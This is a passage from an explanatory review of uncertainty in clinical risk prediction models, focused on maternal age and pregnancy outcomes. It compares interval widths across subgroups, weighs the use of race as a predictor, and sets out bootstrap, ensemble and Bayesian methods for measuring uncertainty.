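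This simple version also treats all the age bands as equally related, although women aged 40–44 are presumably a better guide to the risk at 46 than women aged 18. A more complex model can account for this. For example, *Heterogeneous readmission prediction with hierarchical effect decomposition and regularization* (2026) proposes a model of hospital readmission that shrinks the weights for different diagnoses towards each other, more strongly within the same broad category of disease. But partial pooling alone does not correct a wrongly specified model, as *Heterogeneity and Subgrouping in Modern Statistics and AI* (2026) points out.

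### Equal widths in a model without ethnicity

The model without age gives every woman the same interval, so comparing widths would make it seem equally reliable at every age. Riley and colleagues give an example of how this can also happen with ethnicity.

The researchers used the records of 20,413 intensive-care patients at a Boston hospital, 17% of whom developed acute kidney injury within the model's 48-hour prediction window. The model had nine predictors, including age, blood pressure and creatinine, a blood marker of kidney function. The researchers assumed predictor weights of equal size rather than estimating them from the records, and scaled them to match the overall risk and a c-statistic of 0.78. They then calculated the interval widths to expect from different sample sizes.

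Without ethnicity, the recommended minimum was 511 patients, about 370 of them White and 13 Asian. The expected intervals were 17 percentage points wide on average for both groups. The researchers then added ethnicity, assuming that all other groups had a higher risk than White patients. The extra weights raised the minimum to 795 patients, and the widths now differed between the groups. In the table, the probability of misclassification is the average share of a patient's uncertainty distribution that lies on the wrong side of a 10% risk threshold. The expected numbers were calculated from each group's share of the records.

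| Recorded ethnicity | Expected number among 795 | Mean interval width (percentage points) | Mean probability of misclassification |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| White | 575 | 13 | 10% |
| Unknown | 87 | 21 | 12% |
| Black | 62 | 24 | 13% |
| Hispanic | 28 | 29 | 16% |
| Other | 23 | 32 | 19% |
| Asian | 20 | 35 | 19% |

An interval depends only on the characteristics that the model uses, so the equal widths in the smaller model do not show that its estimates are equally reliable. Without ethnicity, an Asian patient and a White patient with the same nine values get the same estimate and the same interval, and 72% of the patients whose data produced that estimate are White. If Asian patients with those values had twice the risk, their estimates would be far too low, but their intervals would be just as narrow.

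The number of patients probably accounts for most of the gap between 13 and 35 points, but not all of it. With all 20,413 records, which include 508 Asian patients, the average width for Asian patients would fall to roughly 7 points. Some of the gap comes from assuming a higher risk, which widens an interval in percentage points. The larger sample also helped White patients, and by itself would narrow their intervals by about a fifth.

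### Should a model include demographic predictors?

The main argument for including race or ethnicity in a risk model is that it makes predictions more accurate. Ladin, Cuddeback and colleagues, in *Guidance for unbiased predictive information for healthcare decision-making and equity (GUIDE)*, a 2024 consensus statement from a panel of 14 experts, describe a model fitted to more than a million Americans with prediabetes. Black patients were about 35% more likely than White patients to develop diabetes, and a version without race underestimated their risk. If a health system offered a lifestyle programme to the quarter of patients with the highest predicted risk, Black patients would get 31% of the places if the model left out race and 51% if it included race.

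*Methods for Using Race and Ethnicity in Prediction Models*, a study of lung cancer screening, likewise found that removing race and ethnicity worsened the models' calibration and made far fewer African Americans eligible for screening. The study had too little data on Asian and Hispanic Americans to estimate precisely how well even the full model was calibrated for them.

Critics object that race is a social category, so a weight for race may reflect poverty, racism or poor access to care but be mistaken for a biological effect. A well-known example is a calculator that predicts whether a woman who has had a caesarean can give birth vaginally. *Reexamining the use of race in medical algorithms* describes how it gave Black and Hispanic women a lower predicted chance of success. Its developers removed race and ethnicity in 2021, and *Automating Racism*, a study of how the calculator affected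 patients, notes that this may not have reduced its accuracy.

Ladin and colleagues agree that race is a social construct, but argue that prediction needs only a correlation, whatever its cause. This holds as long as the correlation is stable and the outcome means the same thing in every group, but neither is certain. For example, if doctors are quicker to perform caesareans on Black women, records of who gave birth vaginally partly reflect the doctors' behaviour, and a model trained on those records can reproduce that behaviour with excellent calibration.

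Developers can sometimes replace race with clinical information. The developers of UTICalc, a calculator for urinary tract infections in feverish young children, replaced race with the duration of the fever and any history of such infections, and the calculator still detected about 96% of infections. *A Decision-Theoretic Perspective on Fairness in Clinical Predictive Models* (Anderson, Shaikh and colleagues, 2026) compared the two versions. Among 112 Black children, the new version added a recommendation to collect urine by catheter for 27 and removed it for 7. Among 180 other children, it added the recommendation for 8 and removed it for 35. The researchers estimated the value of each child's likely outcome from the costs of care and infection. They found no significant difference between the versions, but with so few children they could easily have missed a modest one.

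The GUIDE panel did not recommend a general rule for using race in predictions. For decisions that doctors and patients make together, it considered its use justifiable when race has a predictive effect that is statistically robust, clinically meaningful and not available from other information. It treated rationing scarce care separately, because accurate predictions alone do not make an allocation fair.

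A wide interval for a small group is a poor reason to drop a predictor. Dropping it narrows the interval but adds no information about the group. A better statistical reason is that the group is so small that its estimated weight is mostly noise, in which case the predictor may make estimates for the group's members worse. Partial pooling or more data from that group would address this problem directly.

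Maternal age is less controversial than race, but it is also a proxy for other factors. *Reevaluating the link between maternal age and stillbirth risk* (Sarnak, Stolte and colleagues, 2026) covers 18.3 million American births and stillbirths. Compared with women aged 20–24, women aged 40 and over had 1.67 times the stillbirth rate at any given stage of pregnancy (95% interval 1.62 to 1.73). After the researchers adjusted for race and ethnicity, number of births, the baby's sex, education and local deprivation, the ratio rose to 3.02 (2.87 to 3.18). For women under 20, the same adjustment lowered the ratio from 1.25 to 0.91.

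Older mothers tend to be better off financially, which hides part of the risk associated with their age. Both ratios for women of 40 and over are precise, but they differ because they compare different groups of women. A model that used age alone would estimate the average older mother's risk fairly well, but would probably underestimate the risk for an older mother with little education who lives in a deprived area.

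### Patients outside the training data

Applicability uncertainty is hardest to see when a model has no data on patients like the one being assessed. Suppose the developer had only the 9,200 women aged 20–39 from the invented cohort. A straight line through the risks at 28 and 37, extended to 47, would give a woman of that age a risk of 8.3%, with an interval of 5.6% to 12.1% that excludes the true risk of 15%. The interval corresponds to an effective sample size of about 290 similar women, although the data include nobody over 39.

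The interval widens as the line extends beyond the data, but only because the slope is uncertain. It doesn't account for the possibility that the risk could stop following the line after age 39. The banded model would have no term for a woman of 47, so its failure would at least be visible.

Andrews and colleagues propose intervals that widen when a model fits the observed data badly, and one of their examples is predicting the outcome at unobserved values. The method helps if how badly a model fits at observed ages indicates how badly it fits at unobserved ones. It would not help here, because a straight line always fits two age groups perfectly and so the intervals would not widen.

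Using a model in another country creates a similar problem, even if the patients look familiar. Thomassen and colleagues used their two models of death after a heart attack, fitted to American patients, to calculate effective sample sizes for 17,796 patients treated elsewhere. With 7 predictors, the distribution of effective sample sizes was very similar to the American one. With 15 predictors, low values were more common abroad, which suggests that more of the foreign patients had combinations of characteristics that were unusual in the American data.

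That is a useful warning, but the calculation uses no outcomes from the new patients. The effective sample sizes would be the same even if foreign patients died twice as often as the original patients with the same characteristics. The calculation also cannot detect differences such as the one between the Swedish and Turkish rates of preterm birth. Finding them requires comparing the predictions with outcomes in the new setting, and there must be enough women aged 45 and over there as well.

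## Measuring uncertainty in machine-learning models

For logistic regression, one short formula gives every patient's interval, but most machine-learning models have no such formula. A random forest, for example, averages the predictions of many decision trees, each of which sorts patients by a series of yes-or-no questions. No simple expression describes how that average would change if the forest were trained on different patients. Developers therefore produce many versions of a model and measure how much their predictions for the same patient differ.

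The spread depends on what differs between the versions. A neural network's predictions depend on the patients in its training data, but also on chance, because training normally starts from random weights and processes the records in random order. A number called the random seed determines these random choices. Jiménez and colleagues count both sources as estimation uncertainty and split the variance of a patient's prediction into two parts:

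total variance = average variance between seeds on the same data + variance between datasets after averaging over seeds

The second part of the uncertainty is how much the prediction would change if the developer had drawn a different sample of patients. The formula for logistic regression measures this part, which should be large for a pregnant woman of 46. *Quantifying Epistemic Uncertainty in Deep Learning* (2021) made the same distinction earlier. The common methods differ in which part they measure.

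### Bootstrap refitting

Riley, Pate and colleagues point out in *Clinical prediction models and the multiverse of madness* that another sample of the same size from the same population could produce a very different model. The bootstrap imitates such samples using the one dataset available. A computer draws 10,000 records at random from a dataset of 10,000 pregnancies, putting each one back after drawing it, so some records appear several times and about 37% don't appear at all. The developer repeats the whole model-building process, including any selection of predictors, on this new sample and applies the resulting model to the patient. After a few hundred repetitions, the middle 95% of the patient's predictions form an interval. If each repetition also uses a new seed, the interval covers both parts of the variance.

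The same predictions can show instability in a subgroup. In a simulated example in *Stability of clinical prediction models developed using statistical or machine learning methods* (Riley and Collins, 2023), the average predicted risk for one subgroup ranged mainly from 10% to 30% across 1,000 models, each developed from a sample of 100 people.

However, the bootstrap can only reuse outcomes that are in the data. Suppose none of the 30 women aged 45 and over in the invented cohort had a stillbirth. No resample could contain a stillbirth in that age band, so a model with a separate term for the band would estimate a risk of practically zero every time. The bootstrap interval would have almost no width, although the Wilson interval for the same 30 women runs from 0% to 11.4%.

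Ordinary resampling also works poorly for some types of model. In *Effective sample size for individual risk predictions*, Thomassen, Hackmann and colleagues (2025) compared it with a parametric bootstrap, which keeps every patient's characteristics but simulates new outcomes from the fitted model's risks. They tested both on artificial data, for which they could calculate how much each prediction really varied. Ordinary resampling gave effective sample sizes that were much too high for a random forest, which would make intervals too narrow, and too low for a neural network. The parametric bootstrap was more accurate for all five types of model tested. It would not help with the missing stillbirths, because a fitted risk of zero produces no simulated cases.

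### Deep ensembles

A deep ensemble consists of several copies of one neural network, trained on the same data with different random seeds. Developers average the copies' predictions and use their spread to measure uncertainty. Since every copy learns from the same patients, the spread does not measure how much the predictions would change with a different sample of patients.

The standard method for fitting a logistic regression normally arrives at the same weights from any starting point, so an ensemble of logistic regressions would have no spread. In the invented cohort, the interval for women aged 45 and over would have zero width instead of running from 6.1% to 32.5%.

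A neural network would have some spread, but it could still hide the difference between age groups. Assume, for illustration, that changing the seed varies the log-odds by a standard deviation of 0.2 at every age, and that drawing other patients adds the standard errors from the banded model. The intervals would then be:

| Age | Estimated risk | Interval from seeds alone | Interval from seeds and other patients |
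| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 28 | 6% | 4.1–8.6% | 4.1–8.7% |
| 46 | 15% | 10.7–20.7% | 5.7–34.1% |

The ensemble's interval is about right for the 28-year-old woman but far too narrow for the 46-year-old. Averaging many networks would nearly eliminate the variation from random seeds. This would reduce the standard error of the log-odds from 0.21 to about 0.05 at age 28, but only from 0.55 to 0.51 at age 46.

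Jain and Bates (2025), in *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty*, measured the uncertainty from the choice of data and from random seeds in four real tasks by training ensembles on many reweighted versions of each dataset. The uncertainty from the choice of data was 11% as large as the uncertainty from seeds for a set of 50,000 small photographs, and 66% as large for 900 images of skin lesions. Seeds mattered more in all four tasks, and Jain and Bates suggest that a bigger ensemble may reduce uncertainty more than extra data would. This seems doubtful for rare groups of patients, because the choice of data mattered most in the smallest dataset, and 30 women in a cohort of 10,000 resemble a very small dataset.

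A small spread in an ensemble's predictions is easy to overinterpret. *Enhancing Multi-Label Thoracic Disease Diagnosis with Deep Ensemble-Based Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) reports an epistemic uncertainty of 0.024 for an ensemble that classifies chest X-rays, compared with an aleatoric uncertainty of 0.307. The paper suggests that the ensemble has largely converged on a near-optimal solution for the existing data. The low epistemic uncertainty shows that the networks make similar predictions, but networks trained on other patients' X-rays might agree with each other on different predictions.

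### Bayesian networks and Monte Carlo dropout

A Bayesian neural network has a probability distribution for each weight instead of a single value. The developer chooses a prior distribution, which describes the weights considered plausible before seeing any data, and training updates it to a posterior distribution. To make a prediction, a computer draws perhaps 200 sets of weights from the posterior and calculates the patient's risk with each set. The posterior should stay wide where data are scarce, so in principle this method reflects the limited number of patients. Jain and Bates found that Bayesian draws and bootstrap refits gave very similar results for a simple logistic regression.

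For a large network, nobody can calculate the posterior exactly. Common approximations often explore only one region of weights that fit the data well, although others may fit equally well. The choice of prior also becomes fairly arbitrary.

Monte Carlo dropout is an approximation that takes less computation. Dropout randomly switches off some of a network's units at each step of training, which limits overfitting. If the developer leaves dropout on after training, running the same patient through the network 100 times gives 100 slightly different risk estimates. Under certain assumptions, their spread approximates a Bayesian posterior. But all 100 estimates come from one network trained on one dataset, and their spread depends partly on the share of units the developer chose to switch off.

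| Method | What varies between predictions | Does the spread show the effect of drawing other patients? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bootstrap refitting | Patients, and seeds if the developer changes them | Yes, approximately |
| Deep ensemble | Seeds | No |
| Bayesian network | Weights drawn from an approximate posterior | In principle, but approximations can miss much of it |
| Monte Carlo dropout | Units switched off | Only through a rough approximation |

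To benchmark several methods, Jiménez and colleagues trained 10 networks on each of 20 simulated datasets and measured how much the predictions varied between seeds and datasets. The methods generally underestimated this variation, even the bootstrap. The tests used continuous outcomes, so the size of the underestimate may differ for predicted risks. Where a network systematically missed the true curve, its estimate of aleatoric uncertainty rose, so error from the poor fit looked like unavoidable chance variation. The researchers recommend treating estimates of epistemic uncertainty as lower bounds and using more than one method.

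### Two hundred networks for the same patients

In *Analyzing The Role Of Model Uncertainty For Electronic Health Records*, Dusenberry, Tran and colleagues (2020) carried out an early study of how this kind of uncertainty differs between patient groups. (They use "model uncertainty" for epistemic uncertainty in general.) They predicted deaths in hospital using MIMIC-III, a public database with records of 46,520 intensive-care patients in Boston. Their model was a recurrent neural network, which processes a patient's medications, test results and clinical notes in order of time. After searching for the best settings, they trained 200 copies that differed only in their random seeds.

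The networks had nearly identical overall scores on the test patients, with a mean AUC of 0.862 and a standard deviation of 0.003 between networks. All were also well calibrated, so a developer could reasonably have chosen any of them. Yet the predicted risk of death for a single patient differed by as much as 57.5 percentage points between networks. This figure is the gap between the highest and lowest of 200 predictions in an extreme case, so it is not comparable with the width of a typical 95% interval.

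The disagreement also affected decisions. The researchers set each network's risk threshold so that it would detect 70% of deaths. Almost all the networks classified some patients the same way, but their classifications of other patients were sharply split.

The researchers compared subgroups using 5,637 hospital stays from the validation data, 3,089 of male patients and 2,548 of female patients. They divided the adults into four age groups of 1,216 each and put 773 newborns in a fifth. Uncertainty rose steadily from one age group to the next and was slightly higher for female patients than for male patients.

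They also measured each network's performance within each group by the area under the precision-recall curve. Precision is the share of flagged patients who die, and recall is the share of deaths that the network flags. Across the 200 networks, the scores for men and women had a correlation of −0.44, so networks that did better for men tended to do worse for women. The scores for the oldest adults were also negatively correlated with those for other age groups, but more weakly (between −0.18 and −0.37).

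These correlations suggest that choosing a network by its overall score can favour one group by accident. They don't show how large the advantage is, since even tiny differences in performance can be strongly correlated. All 200 networks were tested on the same 5,637 hospital stays, so the pattern might differ in another set of patients.

### Does the uncertainty really rise with age?

It is tempting to conclude that the networks had learned less about older patients, but the study offers little support for this. The oldest quarter of adults was as large as the youngest, so there was no shortage of older patients. And because the networks differed only in their seeds, the spread could not directly show the effect of a shortage anyway. (Rarity did seem to matter elsewhere in the study. In a Bayesian version of the network, words that were rare in the clinical notes generally had more uncertain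 weights than common ones.)

Mortality also rose with age, and this alone could make uncertainty rise on the risk scale, because the same spread in log-odds gives a larger spread in risk as p approaches 50%:

spread in risk ≈ p(1−p) × spread in log-odds

Suppose the networks disagree equally about two patients, with a standard deviation of 0.2 on the log-odds scale. If the first patient's risk is about 2%, the standard deviation of the risk is 0.02 × 0.98 × 0.2, or about 0.004. If the second patient's risk is about 20%, the standard deviation is 0.032, about eight times as large. Predictions for a group with higher mortality can therefore look much more uncertain, even if the networks disagree no more about that group on the log-odds scale.

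*Multimodal Deep Learning for Uncertainty-Aware Radiation Pneumonitis Risk Prediction* (2026), a study of lung inflammation after radiotherapy, found that every type of uncertainty was greatest at intermediate predicted risks, which is consistent with the same relationship.

Dusenberry and colleagues note that older groups had higher mortality and that predictions for patients who died were more uncertain on average. They also found that patients with the same average prediction could have quite different spreads, so the level of risk doesn't fully explain the uncertainty. But they measured uncertainty only on the risk scale or in terms of decisions, so it is unclear how much of the age trend would remain on the log-odds scale. Researchers could use the public database and model code to compare spreads in log-odds, or to compare older and younger patients with similar predicted risks.

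The log-odds scale has the opposite problem, because it makes low-risk groups look more uncertain. Consider a simple estimate of the average risk in two groups of 1,000 patients each:

| True risk in the group | Standard error of the risk | Standard error of the log-odds | Effective sample size |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2% | 0.44 percentage points | 0.23 | 1,000 |
| 20% | 1.26 percentage points | 0.08 | 1,000 |

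The high-risk group appears nearly three times as uncertain as the low-risk group on the risk scale, but the reverse is true on the log-odds scale. Comparisons between age bands can also reverse. In the invented cohort, women aged 40–44 have a wider interval in percentage points than those under 20, but a smaller standard error of the log-odds.

Studies that compare groups should therefore report uncertainty in both percentage points and log-odds. Percentage points show whether a patient's risk could fall on the other side of a risk threshold, while log-odds show whether a difference between groups persists after removing the effect of p(1−p). Effective sample size, which is 1,000 for both groups in the table, is a useful third measure.

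Many machine-learning papers instead report mutual information, which is how much learning the model's true weights would be expected to reduce uncertainty about a patient's outcome. For a yes-or-no outcome, Jain and Bates give a large-sample approximation, which is the variance of the risk estimate divided by 2p(1−p). This equals one divided by twice the effective sample size, so a mutual information of 0.005 corresponds to about 100 similar patients.

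### Later studies of random seeds

Several later studies examined how random seeds affect different groups, though often with non-medical data. *An Empirical Investigation into Benchmarking Model Multiplicity for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) studied many image classifiers trained with different seeds and settings. Differences in performance between groups varied about three times as much as overall accuracy, and seeds affected these differences more than any other training choice in the study. The variation was even larger for groups defined by a combination of characteristics.

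*The Cost of Arbitrariness for Individuals* (2024) found that changing the random seed altered predictions more for some demographic groups than for others, both in face images and in toxic comment detection. *Same Model, Different People* (2026) cites similar results from other studies, including one by Ganesh and colleagues that traced substantial variation in group fairness scores to randomness in training.

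These results make it less likely that the negative correlation between men and women in the intensive-care study is peculiar to one hospital. They do not settle the question about age, because they concern other tasks and groups. They also still describe variation between seeds, which is weak evidence about groups with few patients.

### Effective sample sizes for five types of model

In *The Lancet Digital Health*, Thomassen and colleagues measured how much predictions would vary if the models were developed from a different sample of patients. They compared five types of model for predicting death within 30 days of a heart attack. All five were developed from the same 23,034 American patients, 7% of whom died, using the same 15 candidate predictors. The models included elastic net, a form of regression that shrinks weights towards zero, and XGBoost, a form of gradient boosting, which adds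 decision trees one at a time to correct the errors of earlier ones.

The researchers used 200 parametric bootstrap samples to estimate the effective sample size for each patient:

| Model | Lowest | Median | Highest |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Logistic regression | 12 | 2,532 | 63,125 |
| Elastic net | 59 | 1,930 | 6,299 |
| XGBoost | 3 | 353 | 2,595 |
| Neural network | 2 | 193 | 942 |
| Random forest | 1 | 4 | 1,643 |

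In patients from other countries, all five models had c-statistics between 0.82 and 0.83, so discrimination did not reflect these differences. For a patient with a predicted risk of 7%, the standard error would be about half a percentage point with an effective sample size of 2,532 and about 13 percentage points with an effective sample size of 4.

The random forest's median effective sample size may be lower than it would be for new patients. The researchers calculated these figures for patients in the development data, and a random forest's prediction for such a patient can depend heavily on that patient's own outcome. If that outcome had half the weight in the prediction, the effective sample size could not exceed 4, however many other patients there were. They also used default settings for the forest, which careful tuning might have made more stable.

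The values for logistic regression are high because the model uses data from dissimilar patients to inform each prediction, so these values are valid only if the model has the right form. A flexible model makes fewer assumptions, so each prediction relies more on data from very similar patients, and there may be few of them.

In the ovarian tumour study by Barreñada and colleagues, tree-based models also had higher estimation uncertainty than logistic regression, and their uncertainty fell more slowly as the training samples grew.

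None of these figures includes model uncertainty, although the five models often gave the same heart attack patient very different risks. *Multiclass risk models for ovarian malignancy* (Ledger, Ceusters and colleagues, 2023) also found that algorithms with similar discrimination, calibration and clinical utility could suggest different treatment for the same patient. Conformal prediction guarantees average coverage and avoids some difficulties of estimating variances, but its prediction sets do not separate epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty.

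### A simulation for pre-eclampsia

In *A general sample size framework for developing or updating a predictive algorithm*, Riley, Whittle and colleagues (2026) compared types of model using the example of pre-eclampsia, a dangerous pregnancy condition that involves high blood pressure. The models estimate the risk that a woman diagnosed with it will have an adverse outcome before she leaves hospital, which helps doctors decide whether to transfer her to a specialist unit. The nine predictors include maternal age, the stage of pregnancy at diagnosis and blood pressure. About 68% of the women have an adverse outcome.

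The researchers started with about 1.6 million synthetic records that imitated real patients. They treated one logistic regression as the truth, so they knew every woman's exact risk, and set aside 100,000 women as the target population. They drew a development sample from the remaining records, simulated the outcomes, built a model of each type and applied the models to the target population. After 1,000 repetitions with new samples, each woman had 1,000 risk estimates from each type of model. The middle 95% of these estimates formed her interval for that type. Because every repetition used a new sample of patients, this method captures the variation between samples, which a deep ensemble misses.

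The main sample size was 456 women, the recommended minimum for an ordinary logistic regression with these predictors. The researchers also tried a sample size of 75. Ridge regression, like elastic net, shrinks the weights towards zero. The depth of a tree is the maximum number of successive splits leading to a prediction.

| Model | Mean interval width, 75 women (points) | Mean interval width, 456 women (points) | Mean error in the risk, 456 women (points) |
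| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Logistic regression | 66 | 25 | 5.1 |
| Ridge regression | 42 | 22 | 4.8 |
| Random forest, depth 3 | 42 | 21 | 9.0 |
| Random forest, depth 15 | 57 | 52 | 11.2 |
| Gradient boosting, depth 15 | 88 | 88 | 22 |

With 456 women, the mean interval width was between 22 and 25 points for all six versions of regression in the study. The shallow random forest had slightly narrower intervals, at 21 points, but its average error was nearly twice as large. Its predictions were stable partly because they stayed too close to the average risk, so this is another case of narrow intervals around inaccurate predictions.

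The deep forest and gradient boosting did much worse. Trees with 15 levels can separate almost every woman in a sample of 456, so the model can reproduce individual outcomes instead of estimating risks. For gradient boosting, the mean width was still 88 points after a sixfold increase in data.

The simulation probably exaggerates the advantage of regression. The true risks came from a logistic regression with the same nine predictors, so the regression models had the right form. Trees might have compared better if the true risks had depended on complicated combinations of predictors. A depth of 15 is much greater than developers normally choose for gradient boosting, so the 88 points should not be taken as typical of that method. Adverse outcomes were also common, which makes intervals wider in percentage points.

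Maternal age is a predictor, but the main results are averages over all the women, with no breakdown by age band. Riley and colleagues warn that uncertainty may differ considerably between subgroups and that precise estimates for all of them may require much larger samples. If the women in the study had the same age distribution as American mothers, a sample of 456 would include one or two aged 45 and over. The synthetic records and code are public, so other researchers could calculate the interval widths for each age band.

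## What pregnancy models show about maternal age

Age is one of the strongest predictors of whether IVF (fertilising eggs in a laboratory and transferring an embryo to the womb) leads to a live birth, so IVF models are an obvious place to look for differences in certainty between younger and older women. *Machine Learning for Live-Birth Prediction After IVF/ICSI From Structured Clinical Data* (Shahzad, Khan and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 48 studies that used machine learning to predict live birth from clinical records. The review included only studies that reported an AUC or c-statistic. Of these, only 28 reported any form of calibration, and only four gave the calibration slope, which shows whether a model's risks are too extreme or too close to the average. None quantified the uncertainty of individual estimates.

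The reviewers judged 40 of the studies to be at high risk of bias and 7 at unclear risk, mostly because of how the studies analysed their data. Some tested a model on the same patients used to build it, and others used predictors known only after treatment. The only study at low risk covered couples at a Belgian clinic. It used Bayesian additive regression trees (BART), which can give an interval for each patient, but even this study did not quantify individual uncertainty.

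Shahzad and colleagues ask future studies to report discrimination and calibration by age band. That would be a clear improvement, but it might still not show whether the risk estimate for a woman of 44 is less certain than the estimate for a woman of 34.

Pregnancy studies can report four different things about maternal age: how much age improves the prediction, how accurate the model is within each age band, how well it is calibrated within each band, and how uncertain individual estimates are at different ages. Good calibration or equal accuracy across age bands is not evidence that the estimates are equally certain. The invented cohort of 10,000 pregnancies illustrates this. The logistic regression with one term per age band uses age as its only predictor, so all women in a band get the same risk. Its AUC is therefore exactly 0.5 within each band, and it is 0.53 overall. If each band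 has its expected number of complications, the model is perfectly calibrated in all of them. Yet the 95% interval is about 1 percentage point wide for women aged 20–34 and 26 points wide for women aged 45 and over.

### Age as a predictor

Plenty of evidence shows that age helps to predict pregnancy outcomes. *Comparison of global indicators for severe maternal morbidity among South Korean women* covers 6.4 million deliveries from 2003 to 2018. Severe maternal morbidity means life-threatening or other serious complications for the mother. The table uses the CDC's definition, and its totals are calculated from the study's counts.

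| Maternal age | Deliveries | With severe morbidity | Rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 15–19 | 24,041 | 862 | 3.6% |
| 20–24 | 320,013 | 6,999 | 2.2% |
| 25–29 | 1,791,722 | 34,153 | 1.9% |
| 30–34 | 2,987,004 | 65,872 | 2.2% |
| 35–39 | 1,136,228 | 35,550 | 3.1% |
| 40–44 | 156,641 | 7,703 | 4.9% |
| 45 and over | 5,442 | 394 | 7.2% |

The rate of severe morbidity is lowest in the late twenties and rises at younger and older ages, so a straight line through age would fit badly. Only about one delivery in 1,200 was to a woman of 45 or over, but 16 years of national data still give a quite precise estimate of the average risk in this group, with a 95% interval of about 6.6% to 8.0%. The choice of definition affects the estimate much more than the sample size does. Under the study's three other definitions, the rate at 45 and over was 1.5%, 3.8% and 8.2%.

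These are averages for whole age bands, however, and a model with more predictors has to estimate risks for much smaller groups.

Age is also a leading predictor in IVF models. In an early American study included in the review, a model with age alone had an AUC of 0.68, while a model with many clinical and embryological variables reached 0.80. In *Development and validation of interpretable machine learning models*, Fu, Qin and colleagues (2026) predicted live birth from 7,773 egg collections at a Chinese hospital. Of their eight predictors, the woman's age had the largest average effect on the predictions, slightly ahead of embryo quality. The effect of age changed most noticeably around 38 to 40.

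Models for the general population use age too. *Machine Learning–Based First-Trimester Antenatal Risk Prediction for Adverse Maternal and Neonatal Outcomes* (2026) describes separate models for Sweden (built from 727,354 pregnancies), Chile (5,934) and Singapore (37,813). The models use information available by 14 weeks to predict whether the mother or baby will have any of a list of serious problems, including preterm birth, stillbirth and heavy bleeding. Maternal age was among the most influential predictors in Sweden and Singapore, while medical factors such as the use of blood pressure drugs mattered somewhat more in Chile.

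Some clinical rules use age without calculating a probability. *Preeclampsia Prevention by Timed Birth at Term* describes the UK guidance on pre-eclampsia, which counts an age over 40 as one of five moderate risk factors. A woman with two moderate factors, or one high-risk factor such as diabetes, counts as high risk. A 42-year-old expecting her first baby has two moderate factors and so counts as high risk, while a 38-year-old expecting her first baby does not unless she has another factor. The rule is easy to apply, but it doesn't give either woman a risk estimate or an uncertainty interval.

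The importance of age in a model is a poor guide to how well the model works at a particular age. Importance scores are averages over all patients, most of whom are of typical ages. At least three of the IVF studies in the review included only women aged 40 or under. Even if their models depend heavily on age, they have no data on women of 43, so an estimate for a woman of that age would have a great deal of applicability uncertainty.

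### Accuracy within age bands

A model's AUC is often lower within an age band than overall, because women in the band are close in age and so age helps little in ranking their risks. A restricted group also tends to have a narrower range of risks, which makes its members harder to rank. AUC can also differ between diagnoses. Shahzad and colleagues report that one IVF model had an AUC of 0.63 among women with polycystic ovary syndrome and 0.80 among women with endometriosis. The lower AUC doesn't necessarily mean that the model's predicted risks are less accurate for women with polycystic ovary syndrome.

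*AI prediction models based on time-lapse imaging for good embryos* partly separates these effects by comparing two models within each age group, one that uses only the woman's age and one that also uses images of the embryo. The images helped to rank embryos among women of similar age, so the second model was not using them only to infer age. However, the age groups were small and the intervals around the AUCs were wide.

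*Factors associated with prior pregnancy loss among multigravid women* used data from an African population to identify women who had already lost a pregnancy. The AUC of its random forest ranged from 0.75 at ages 25–29 to 0.56 at 35 and over, which is only slightly better than chance. The study treated a subgroup's result as reliable only if the subgroup had at least 20 women with a prior loss and at least 20 without. The group aged under 20 had only 17 women, so its result did not meet this standard. Because the model identified past losses, its results may not carry over to predicting future ones.

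*Development and validation of a risk prediction model for postpartum metabolic syndrome* presents a model that predicts which women with gestational diabetes will later develop metabolic syndrome, a cluster of problems such as high blood pressure and high blood sugar. In the validation data, the AUC was 0.835 for women aged 35 and over and 0.804 for younger women, which the paper presents as support for using the model broadly. But the older group had only 26 women and the younger group had 92. Even if exactly half of the 26 had developed the syndrome, which would be close to the best case for precision, a standard approximation gives a 95% interval of about 0.61 to 0.94 for the older group's AUC. The older group's true AUC could easily be much higher or much lower than the younger group's.

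An interval around an AUC also differs from an interval around a woman's predicted risk. The AUC interval shows how precisely a study measured the model's ability to rank a group of women by risk, and it depends on the number of women in the test data. The interval around a woman's risk depends mostly on the data used to build the model. If that data included few older women, the model's risk estimates for them could be very uncertain even if a developer tested it on a million older women and measured its AUC almost exactly.

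### One cut-off for all ages

Accuracy can also mean how well a model identifies the women who need attention. In *The Application of a Standard Risk Threshold*, James, Mccoy and colleagues (2024) examined a risk score for severe maternal morbidity among 53,982 women who gave birth in one American health system between 2016 and 2020. Overall, the score was well calibrated and had a c-statistic of 0.755. The researchers flagged the 10% of women with the highest predicted risks and applied the same cut-off to every subgroup.

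They then calculated the sensitivity (or recall, the share of severe cases that the score flagged) and the positive predictive value (or precision, the share of flagged women who had severe morbidity). Sensitivity was 36.6% among women under 35, lower than among women of 35 and over. It was also lower among women having their first baby (38.9%), non-White or Hispanic women (40.7%) and women planning a vaginal birth (40.9%) than in their respective comparison groups. The positive predictive value was 7.8% for term births and 29.7% for preterm births, and 8.7% for planned vaginal births and 17.7% for planned caesareans. The researchers do not highlight a difference in predictive value by age.

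The score missed nearly two-thirds of the younger women who had severe morbidity. That matters for their care, but it does not show that their risk estimates were less certain or less accurate, because a single cut-off can produce such a gap between age groups even if every woman's predicted risk is exactly right.

Suppose that another complication in the invented cohort has a risk of 20% for some women and 2% for the rest, and that the clinic flags everyone with a risk of 20%. The high-risk women make up 5% of those under 35 and 15% of those aged 35 and over. The illustrative results are:

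| Maternal age | Women | Flagged | Complications among flagged women | All complications | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Under 35 | 8,000 | 400 | 80 | 232 | 34% | 20% |
| 35 and over | 2,000 | 300 | 60 | 94 | 64% | 20% |

The sensitivity is much lower for younger women because a larger share of their complications occurs among the many women at low risk. Epistemic uncertainty is zero in both groups. In the real study, the gap may have come from a similar difference in the distribution of risks, from poorer predictions for younger women, or from both. Checking calibration within each age group would help distinguish these explanations.

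### Calibration within age bands

At least one of the 48 IVF studies seems to have reported calibration within subgroups, although Shahzad and colleagues say that none did. Their review includes a study by Fu and colleagues with the same number of egg collections and the same AUCs as the Chinese study described above, and the published paper assesses calibration by age. Fu and colleagues divided women into four age bands (under 35, 35–37, 38–40 and over 40). For each band, they calculated the AUC with a bootstrap interval, a calibration curve and the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (counted as 1 or 0).

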